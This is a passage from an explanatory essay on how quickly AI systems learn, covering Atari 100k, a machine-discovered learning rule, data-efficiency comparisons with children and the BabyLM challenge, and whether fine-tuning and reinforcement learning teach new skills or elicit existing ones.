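*Mixture-of-World Models* is more relevant to transfer because it trains a single network on all 26 games. That network averaged 110%, while STORM, an earlier method that trains a separate network for each game, averaged 114%. So one network can learn many games, and this one took up about half the storage. If it had learned something general about playing, one would expect practice at the other 25 games to raise the average score, but it brought no clear improvement.

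Human-level scores on Atari 100k are hard to interpret as evidence about the hypothesis. Christiano thought the test was "totally unrelated" to how people learn such games quickly, because most of what the machine has to learn is perception. People already have years of experience of seeing objects move, while the machine has to learn what a ball is during the same two hours of play. In that respect, the machine's scores are more impressive than they look. But two hours is a long time to learn simple games that people can play acceptably within minutes.

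### A learning rule found by machine

People designed every learning algorithm described so far. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to basic ideas such as value functions. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) then reported in *Nature* that a learning rule discovered by a machine had matched or beaten the best human-designed rules on several difficult tests.

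A learning rule determines how a system should change its parameters after it acts and receives the reward. People usually write it as equations. The DeepMind team instead used a second neural network, which started with random parameters and so was useless as a rule at first. Many agents learned with this rule, each in its own game. The team measured how well the agents did, calculated which changes to the rule would have made them learn better, made those changes and repeated the process. The rule also had the agents make extra predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. Some of these turned out to be about large upcoming rewards.

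The team developed one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. Without further changes, it also performed well when used to train agents in two other collections of games with very different screens and controls. The team developed a later version, Disco103, on all three collections. They tested both versions on further games, including NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game. The rules improved as the team developed them on more games and more varied ones.

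This is good evidence that search can find general learning rules, so the hypothesis depends less on a person having the right idea. As with AlphaZero, the rule carried over to new games, but the agents still had to learn each game themselves. It is weaker evidence that the rule is simple, because the rule is a neural network full of adjusted numbers rather than a few principles, although the procedure that produced it is fairly short to describe. People also designed the agents, the games and the method for improving the rule. The search needed hundreds of agents practising in parallel, so it would be hard to repeat for skills where large amounts of practice are hard to get.

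### Which skills are like games?

These successes have three things in common. The learner could practise as often as the experiment required, it received a clear score, and losing did no harm. Some human skills also meet these conditions, but many don't:

| Skill | Endless practice | Clear score | Harmless failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing short programs | Yes | Yes, with good tests | Yes, on an isolated computer |
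| Landing an aircraft | In a simulator | Mostly | In a simulator |
| Carpentry | Slow, and uses up wood | Partly | Mostly |
| Diplomacy | No | People disagree | No |

Proving theorems belongs near the top of the table because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Practicing aircraft landings depends on a simulator, which works because engineers understand aerodynamics well. Nobody understands a foreign ministry well enough to simulate one as reliably.

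The work on Atari shows that a learner can manage with two hours of practice instead of 925. It can also do without the exact rules that AlphaZero needed, if it can learn a world model. But two hours of Atari contain 100,000 actions, and in most of the games the score changes often. A diplomat who finishes one negotiation a month sees fewer than 500 results in a forty-year career. Reducing the need for a clear score has proved harder, as Freeway shows, and a diplomat may wait years to find out whether an agreement was good.

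## How much more text do machines need than children?

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can't generate all its own training data, and it trains on far more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. "Quickly" here means with little data, and children need much less than language models do.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person who hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train the most capable models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Training on 10 trillion tokens gives a model 50,000 times as much text as the person, and training on 100 trillion gives it 500,000 times as much. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, which would require about 200 trillion training tokens.

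His figure for people is plausible but rather high. At 2,000 words an hour, 16 waking hours come to 32,000 words a day, or about 12 million a year. *Growing Up in a Digital World* recorded what 84 two-year-olds heard and found an average of 17,267 adult words a day. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year.

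| Estimate | Words per day | Over 18 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patel | 32,000 | 210 million |
| Recordings, average child | 17,267 | 113 million |
| Recordings, lowest | 4,228 | 28 million |
| Recordings, highest | 34,418 | 226 million |
| 2 to 7 million words a year | 5,500 to 19,000 | 36 to 126 million |

The recordings leave out reading and school, which add many more words later. Reading for an hour a day at 200 words a minute gives a teenager another 12,000 words daily. But the choice of estimate hardly matters, because even with the highest recording and the smaller model, the model gets over 30,000 times as much text.

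*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3 with the 100 million words that a 13-year-old may have encountered. It describes the difference as three to four orders of magnitude, but the two figures differ by about five.

These totals don't include the practice models get after pretraining. Patel points out that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times.

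### Is the comparison fair?

Children get much more than words. They see, hear and touch things all day, and they learn a lot about what "cup" means by handling cups. Patel thinks counting all the senses would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, the gap shrinks to a factor of 100 to 1,000.

The gap between machines and children disappears if we count what children see as well as the words they hear. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch et al., 2006) estimates that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. A child is awake for roughly 200 million seconds in the first twelve years, so one eye would send about 250 terabytes. Llama 3's training text takes up about 30 terabytes at two bytes a token. However, a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next, so most of what the eye sends is repetition.

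Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf from birth have the same general intelligence as everyone else. His reply is strong for blind people, who lose the largest part of the sensory stream and still learn law and mathematics. It doesn't show that the senses are unnecessary, because blind people still touch things and move around. His argument about deaf people is weaker. He says that those who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language, but a deaf child with signing parents presumably sees about as much language as a hearing child hears. Deaf children who get little language early on are often harmed by the lack of it, as the late arrivals at the Nicaraguan schools were.

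Children also get responses to what they say. The two-year-olds in *Growing Up in a Digital World* took part in an average of 829 exchanges a day, or about 300,000 a year. A parent can correct a child's mistake immediately, and the child can ask about exactly what it doesn't understand. A model in pretraining gets whatever text comes next, even if it has already learned what that text could teach it. This difference probably explains some of the gap, but nobody has measured how much.

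A frontier model also learns far more than any one person, from Portuguese tax law to the chemistry of pottery glazes. If only one token in 1,000 helps it learn what an educated adult knows, the relevant gap is a factor of 50 to 500. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) reported in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* that models even outperform people at the pretraining task, so matching people at that task would take much less text than developers use.

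Patel answers that models still need a great deal of data for each additional skill. AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill, while an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. He rejects evolution as an explanation for the gap, arguing that the genome is too small to hold a trained model's parameters.

### Would a larger model need less text?

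Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is very large. Patel estimates that it has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, while a frontier model has perhaps 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse does about as much as a parameter, the brain is 20 times larger.

The earlier formula for the average penalty per token, with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, shows how much this could help:

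$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}.$$

A compute-optimal model has the lowest penalty achievable with the computation its developers spent. That computation is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, the number of parameters times the amount of text, so for a fixed amount, a model with 1% more parameters has to be trained on about 1% less text.

1. Adding 1% more parameters reduces the second term by about $a$ percent of itself. Removing 1% of the text increases the third term by about $b$ percent of itself. At the optimum these changes cancel out, so $a \cdot A/N^a = b \cdot B/D^b$.
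2. The penalty for limited size is therefore $b/a$ times the penalty for limited text. Together they come to $(1 + b/a) \cdot B/D^b$.
3. With unlimited parameters, the penalty for size disappears. The text can then shrink to $D'$ tokens, where $B/D'^b$ equals the old total of both penalties.

Solving for the saving gives

$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}.$$

With the Chinchilla study's constants, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$, even an infinitely large model could cut the text needed by a factor of only about 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* as $a = 0.348$ and $b = 0.366$, which lowers the limit to about 7.1. A model 20 times larger, as Patel takes the brain to be, would cut the text by a factor of only 4 or 5. Patel, who rounds the limit to 10, concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve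 altogether".

The saving depends on how much text the model was trained on for its size. Developers often train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheap to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual compute-optimal ratio as 20 tokens per parameter and reports that some developers use 2,000. For a model trained at 2,000 tokens per parameter, the same reasoning gives a saving of about 160 times, because the model was much too small for its text. This probably doesn't apply to the largest models, since Patel's figures of 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens work out at 20 tokens per parameter.

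The formula also assumes that a model sees each token once. Its constants come from one family of training methods, and applying it here means extrapolating far beyond the models researchers used to fit it. It shows that making today's models larger won't close the gap, but it can't rule out that a method with different constants would.

### The BabyLM challenge

A more direct approach is to give a model only as much text as a child gets. Entrants to BabyLM, a research competition that began in 2023, train language models on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. They can choose their own text or use the organisers' collection. The 100-million-word version of that collection has 29 million words from conversations with children and 26 million from children's stories, with most of the rest from film subtitles, simple encyclopaedia articles and adult dialogue.

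Entrants in the first two rounds of the BabyLM Challenge could repeat the text as often as they liked. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that more repetition had improved the scores, which favoured teams with more computing power. The third round therefore limited training to 100 million words, including repeats, in the smaller track and a billion in the larger.

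The best-known test in the competition is BLiMP, which consists of pairs of sentences such as "The keys on the table are rusty" and "The keys on the table is rusty". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Other tests cover reading comprehension, knowledge of the world, and keeping track of what is in several boxes as someone moves things between them.

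Changes to the model's design or training task have usually helped most. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. The 2025 winner in the smaller track hides the words that the model finds hardest to predict more often than the easy ones. In the larger track, the winner was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text after the training program has hidden anything from a few words to nearly all of them. These are the average scores on language tasks that Charpentier and colleagues report:

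| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, standard training | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Winner of the 2025 round | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. On these tasks, a better method more than made up for having a tenth of the text, although the organisers trained GPT-2 only as a simple baseline. The table also shows slow progress, because the 2025 winner in the larger track didn't beat the previous year's method.

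Some popular ideas about children's learning have done badly in the competition. Many entrants have tried giving the model easy text first, as parents do, but this hasn't helped consistently. Nobody beat the organisers' own models in the 2024 track that combined text with images, and the single 2025 entry in that track also fell short. (The organisers think the format in which they supplied the images may be partly to blame, and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling a cup.)

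The 2025 round also tested learning from feedback. In the winning entry of a new track, the model continued a story and a larger model graded the result for coherence, readability and creativity. The smaller model averaged 54.4, slightly less than GPT-2 trained on ordinary text. Automatic story grading is not much like a parent's feedback, so this is evidence against only one kind of feedback.

### What a childhood's worth of text teaches

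Models can learn a lot of grammar from this little text, and for this skill most of the millionfold gap seems to disappear. On BLiMP, some 2025 entries did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which Meta had trained on trillions of tokens. Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first round that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet by mechanisms that resemble a child's.

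Other skills lag behind. None of the 2025 entries matched people or the large Llama model on the reading comprehension tests. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) gives newer scores, from July 2026, for models trained on 10 million words:

| Test | GPT-2 | Looped GPT-BERT | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 65.2 | 71.2 | 50 |
| Knowledge of the world (EWoK) | 50.6 | 49.1 | 50 |
| Properties of concepts (COMPS) | 51.8 | 51.0 | 50 |
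| Tracking objects | 19.1 | 15.8 | 20 |

Both models learned some grammar and almost nothing else that these tests measure. The failures are hard to interpret because the average child in the recordings hears 10 million words in about 19 months. Children also learn what happens to a dropped cup mainly by dropping cups, so the models may have done badly because they lacked experience rather than because their learning algorithm is poor.

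The results for conversation are more troubling, because they come from models trained on 100 million words. Charpentier and colleagues describe a study by Askari and colleagues (2025), who tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. The models fell well short of children's abilities. The competition's organisers also found that its models couldn't reliably learn a task from examples in their input. They cite earlier research suggesting that the mechanism for this develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 12 to 25 times Patel's figure for one childhood.

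Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, doubt that even the grammar results reveal much about children. They find that such models generally remain below human level on tests of syntax. The training also differs from how children encounter language, because a model can go through the same text ten times while a child hears most sentences once. Only about 19% of the 2024 winning entry's training text was transcribed speech. A third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of artificial textbooks and stories that a large language model wrote. That model had learned from far more than 100 million words, so the entry benefited indirectly from text outside its limit.

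Bazin and colleagues also report that using more realistic speech had limited and mixed effects on test scores. If parents' way of talking were the main reason children learn so efficiently, models should benefit from it too.

The 2026 round has English tracks of the same two sizes and a new multilingual track, which will focus on English, Dutch and Chinese, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026). ACL's *The 2nd BabyLM Workshop* says the meeting will be in Budapest on 28 October. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English grammar score on the public leaderboard on 6 May was 80.75%, in the 100-million-word track. People score about 89% on the grammar test BLiMP, according to its creators.

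Looped GPT-BERT, one of the 2026 entries, passes its input through the same few layers several times. It scores higher on grammar than GPT-2, though it has only 12 million parameters to GPT-2's 124 million. This suggests that adding parameters isn't the only way to make better use of such scarce text.

### Getting more from the same text

Companies are also interested in models that learn from less text, because they may run short of it. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the text on the web grows by 3%. They asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to be Patel's estimate for a childhood.

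The obvious way to get more from limited text is to train a larger model and repeat the text. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that training on the same text for up to four passes works almost as well as training on new text. After more passes, a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Kim and colleagues had the same problem when they increased model size, and their model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

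They made two main changes. The first was much stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely. They used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, and the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. With this setting, larger models did steadily better. The second change was ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns from the same text, so the average is better than any one of them.

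The table below shows the lowest penalty each approach could reach. The last column converts each penalty into the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a reader just as unsure.

| Approach | Penalty per token | Equally likely tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition and larger models | 3.75 | 43 |
| With strong regularisation | 3.43 | 31 |
| With regularisation and ensembling | 3.17 | 24 |

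The last two rows are extrapolations to infinitely large models and, for ensembling, infinitely many of them. The standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best result in the table. Without extrapolation, it would need 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. The researchers found similar gains on datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens. One small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

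Their most impressive figure, a claimed 17.5-fold reduction in the text needed, comes from a different experiment, in which they gave a Llama model with 3 billion parameters further training on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion. But the single model used another team's original training settings, while Kim and colleagues had improved the settings for the ensemble. Better settings alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5% with no extra text, so the reduction due to repetition and ensembling must be smaller than 17.5-fold. The Llama model had also already been trained on an enormous amount of text.

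Diffusion models may get more out of repeated text than ordinary models do. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai et al., 2025) found that repeated text stayed almost as useful to them as new text for about 100 passes, presumably because the training program hides different words each time. For ordinary models, the limit is about four passes. But diffusion models learn less from each pass, so they aren't 25 times as data-efficient.

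A model can also generate new training text from the text it already has. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang and colleagues (2025) found pairs of related documents in a training collection, trained a model to produce one from the other, and used it to write additional documents. Training on the original and generated documents together gave up to 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have given. If scores rise by the same amount each time the text doubles, a 60% gain is equivalent to having about six times as much real text.

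### How much of the gap is left?

None of these gains comes close to 50,000 on its own, so it's worth seeing what they would achieve together. A very generous calculation multiplies them all:

| Change | Saving in text | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlimited parameters | 8.5x | Scaling formula |
| Four passes over the text | 4x | Experiments |
| Regularisation and ensembling | 5.2x | Extrapolation from experiments |
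| Text written by the model | 6x | Rough conversion of the best result |
| All four | about 1,000x | Assumes they multiply |

A thousandfold saving would reduce the gap from 50,000–500,000 times to 50–500 times. The real gap is probably much larger, because the savings overlap. For example, an infinitely large model would memorise repeated text more easily, and training on a model's own writing may have some of the same effect as ensembling. Nobody has shown that all four work together in a large model.

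A remaining 50- to 500-fold gap is small enough that the model's wider knowledge and the child's sensory experience could explain it, so comparing totals doesn't prove that today's algorithms lack some central idea. BabyLM is better evidence that something is missing, because its models don't have to learn that wider knowledge and still understand conversation less well than children do. But they have also never seen or touched anything, so they may lack experience rather than a central idea.

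A lack of computation probably doesn't explain why machines need more text than children. For 200 million tokens, the usual rule recommends a single model with 10 million parameters, trained in one pass over the text. Kim and colleagues' ensemble of five models, each trained for roughly 16 passes, used about 11,000 times as much computation as that, but still only about 1/270,000 of what it took to train the largest Llama 3 model. Companies could easily afford to use far more computation on a childhood's worth of text if they had a method that made good use of it. Ensembles and regularisation aren't enough, since the estimated limit of 3.17 already assumes unlimited computation.

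## Can a trained model learn a new skill from a few examples?

BabyLM's models start with random parameters. A model that has already trained on trillions of tokens may learn its next skill much faster. Some of these models have improved enormously after extra training on a thousand examples, or even on one. If that extra training teaches them new skills, developers have to go through the slow part of learning only once, and later skills could require few examples.

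The other possibility is elicitation, in which the examples bring out a skill the model already has. If a retired pianist plays well again after a week of practice, that doesn't show that people can learn the piano in a week. Similarly, a model trained on millions of solved equations may need the examples only to indicate which of its existing skills to use.

Researchers have two main ways to tell whether a model has learned a new skill or become more reliable at one it already had. They can test it on material that was absent from its training, such as newly generated problems or a language that hardly appears on the web. They can also let it attempt each problem hundreds of times before the extra training and again afterwards. If it already succeeded occasionally, the training made an existing ability more reliable. If it succeeds only after the training, it has probably gained something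 new.

### A thousand worked solutions

Two teams fine-tuned the same model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in early 2025. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 hard questions, each with a long worked solution written by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 worked solutions from people and several AI models.

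| Test | s1: before | s1: after | LIMO: before | LIMO: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (school competition) | 26.7% | 50.0% | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| MATH-500 (mixed competition problems) | 84.0% | 92.6% | 79.4% | 94.8% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 49.0% | 56.6% | 48.0% | 66.7% |

The "before" scores are for the same model, but on AIME they differ by ten points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the teams measured the scores differently. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers similarly differed from those in official or standardised tests. Small gains on such tests therefore mean little, but the gains here are too large to dismiss.

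Both teams think they elicited an ability that was already there, and their own data supports this. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in s1's training set to be correct. That many errors would be a serious problem for a student learning mathematics from the solutions, but they would matter much less to a model that could already do the mathematics and needed only to learn to write long solutions and check them often. The s1 team also got some of the benefit from a method that required no training. When the model produced its stop signal, they replaced it with the word "Wait", and the model often went back and found a mistake. This raised the AIME score from 15 problems to 17.

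The LIMO team also gave their 817 solutions to Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size whose pretraining had included less and poorer mathematics. It scored only 10.0% on AIME. The difference in pretraining determined whether the examples were enough. According to the paper, Llama 3's training text included 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone. That is about 18,500 times Patel's estimate of all the language a person takes in by adulthood.

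Even the small number of examples is a little misleading, because researchers selected them from much larger sets. LIMO's team started with tens of millions of problems and used strong models to remove the easy ones. The s1 team chose 1,000 questions from a set of 59,000. Their model scored 50.0% on AIME when trained on those questions, but 36.7% when trained on 1,000 picked at random from the same set.

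Still, the new habits transferred widely. None of LIMO's training problems were in Chinese, yet its score on a Chinese school competition rose from 27.3% to 75.4%. If fine-tuning can bring out a way of working across a whole field, a model may need little extra training to gain much practical skill in any subject that its pretraining covered well.

### Practice on checkable problems

Reinforcement learning doesn't need worked solutions at all. For mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the right one and give a reward of 1 or 0. A common method, called GRPO, works like this:

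1. The model attempts the same problem several times, say eight.
2. The program grades each attempt and works out the average. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25.
3. The training algorithm makes every token in the above-average attempts somewhat more likely, and every token in the others less likely.
4. The model moves on to more problems, and later returns to the same ones.

If all eight attempts fail, none is better than average and the algorithm learns nothing. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts give a useful signal. The method therefore depends heavily on what the model can already do.

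DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero from its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek skipped worked examples and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), and taking the most common of many answers raised it to 86.7%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the finished R1 model, which had further training, did better than the average human competitor. However, R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages within a single answer.

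In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen mathematics model on a single problem, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

This learning is less quick than it sounds, because the model attempted its one problem about two million times in a run of 2,000 training steps, with 1,024 attempts per step. The model also doesn't have to learn anything new from the problem. One problem that worked well was to calculate wind speed from the pressure on a sail. The untrained model could already do every part of the calculation except, at times, the final cube root. In more than half of 128 attempts, it answered 12.7, which is more accurate than the official answer of 12.8 that earned the reward.

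Wang and colleagues also found that much of the gain came from correcting the format of the answers, whether the model was trained on one problem or a thousand. The score rose by 27 points even when they gave no reward for correctness and only trained the model to vary its output. The model clearly already had a lot of mathematical ability that the first test had not measured.

### Random rewards

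Surprising evidence for elicitation comes from training with random rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model or from a quirk of the training method that brought it out.

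*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability, in proportion to its current value. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while one with a probability of 85% can rise to 100%. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen habits that are already strong. One of Qwen's strong habits is to write its reasoning as code, which happens to help with mathematics. Models from the Llama and OLMo families, which had different habits, gained little or got worse.

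Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems. It completed none of the problems from a test published after its release. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same memorisation in the newer Qwen3-8B.

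Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. On these, random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Correct rewards produced steady gains, beyond the ceiling the researchers had estimated for the untrained model. This is some of the better evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than help a model recall what it has already learned, although long arithmetic is a narrow skill.

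Researchers still disagree about the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is, and argues that its own training data was not contaminated. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists clipping, memorised tests and the general strength of the model as competing explanations, and considers the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and settings. But under all three explanations, the model already had the useful knowledge before the training began.

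Some researchers now deliberately use random rewards to find out what a model can already do. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used strings of random tokens as the "questions". The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction was apparently enough to bring out useful behaviour, and the random updates then reinforced some of it.

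### Giving the untrained model more tries

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by a measure called pass@k. A problem counts as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. For a model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of this is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

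A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will seem unable to solve it if it gets one attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Across all the tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better than the untrained ones when given one attempt, but worse when given many. On a mathematics test called Minerva, for example, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

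Training can help and hurt a model at the same time. Suppose an untrained model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one could solve only the first.

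Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made models more likely to choose good lines of reasoning they could already produce. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did add to what the small model could solve. It did better than before however many attempts it was allowed. This fits the idea that imitation can teach a model something new, while a model that practises alone can reinforce only what it happens to try.

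Pass@k can overstate an untrained model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem about 23% of the time. The researchers therefore read the untrained model's reasoning on some of the hardest problems it had answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for most of them. They got similar results in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests, so guessing can't explain the whole pattern.

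A model that finds the right answer once in 256 tries is also of little use to anyone who can't recognise that answer. If training lets the model find it on the first try, the model is more useful in practice, even if researchers call the improvement elicitation.

### Where new ability might come from

More recent work has found gains that are harder to explain as elicitation. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve some others. The total number of solvable problems could therefore fall even as the model learned to solve new ones. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised its pass@256 on difficult tests above the untrained model's.

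The untrained model could probably solve a few of these problems, but only rarely. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The fairest comparison would be with a second batch of 256 attempts by the untrained model, which would presumably solve a few of these problems too.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sides. A long solution works only if every step is right. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, a 50-step solution works about once in 70,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the same solution works about once in 13. No single step is new, but the model can now solve problems that were out of its reach in practice. Much human skill grows the same way. A beginner at carpentry can make each cut that a cabinet requires, but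 not reliably enough to build the whole cabinet.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were close to zero early in training and grew steadily. It interprets them as new abilities. Most features linked to reasoning were already in the untrained model and only became stronger. The finding is suggestive, but a new internal feature doesn't necessarily mean that the model can do anything new.

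*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that training should treat keeping rare abilities, making good ones reliable and discovering new ones as separate jobs. Ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers mostly makes good abilities reliable. AlphaZero's search supplied better moves than its network would have chosen, but a language model trained on its own attempts usually has no such source of better answers.

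Most of these experiments used fairly small models and short training runs, so they may underestimate what large companies achieve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. This is evidence of new ability, because the model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written. It isn't evidence of quick learning, because the result came after an enormous amount of training.

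### A language from one grammar book

A model can also learn from material in its input, without any change to its parameters. This in-context learning can take few examples and little time. But a model seems to acquire this ability only after pretraining on billions of tokens, so the slow training procedure produces a faster learner.

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, is a good test because almost no text in it appears on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave models several hundred pages of a linguist's materials, including a grammar, a word list and sentences with translations. For comparison, one person learned the language from the same materials. The researchers scored each translation by how many short runs of letters it shared with a reference translation,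 with 100 as a perfect match.

| Direction | Best model in 2023 | Person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole grammar book at once, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. One learner is too few for a firm comparison, and someone living among Kalamang speakers would presumably do far better. But this still counts as acquisition by the first test, because the models are very unlikely to have known the language beforehand.

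It is less clear that the models learned from the grammar. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all of the improvement in translation came from the examples. Fine-tuning an ordinary translation model on those sentences gave comparable results. A short summary of the language's grammatical features did help with more technical tasks, such as labelling the parts of words.

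To reach human-level skill quickly, a general learner would need to use explanations as well as examples. A new employee who reads that refunds above a certain amount need a manager's approval can follow the rule without seeing 50 refunds. *CL-bench* (2026), by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, tests this kind of learning. Its 1,899 tasks depend on documents that experts invented, altered or took from obscure sources, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for an unfamiliar product. GPT-5.1 could do fewer than 1% of the tasks without the documents.

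With the documents, the best of the ten models tested, GPT-5.1, completed only 23.7% of the tasks. To count as complete, an answer had to meet every requirement on a long list. Models often ignored the documents or misapplied them. All ten are now several generations old, and newer models may do much better. But the results show that a model can be excellent at mathematics and still be poor at following a new set of written rules.

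### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests in-context learning without any documents. It is the latest in a series of tests associated with François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition. The system is put in an unfamiliar game made of simple shapes and colours, without being told the rules or the goal. It has to experiment to work out how the game works and what counts as winning, then plan its moves. People with no preparation have solved every game.

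The score depends on how many actions a system needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that ten people play each game for the first time and the second-best becomes the standard. On each level the system then earns

$$\left(\frac{\text{person's actions}}{\text{system's actions}}\right)^2,$$

up to a maximum of 100%. If the person needed 10 actions and the system needs 20, it gets 25%. Thinking between actions is free, so the test measures quickness in terms of experience and ignores computation.

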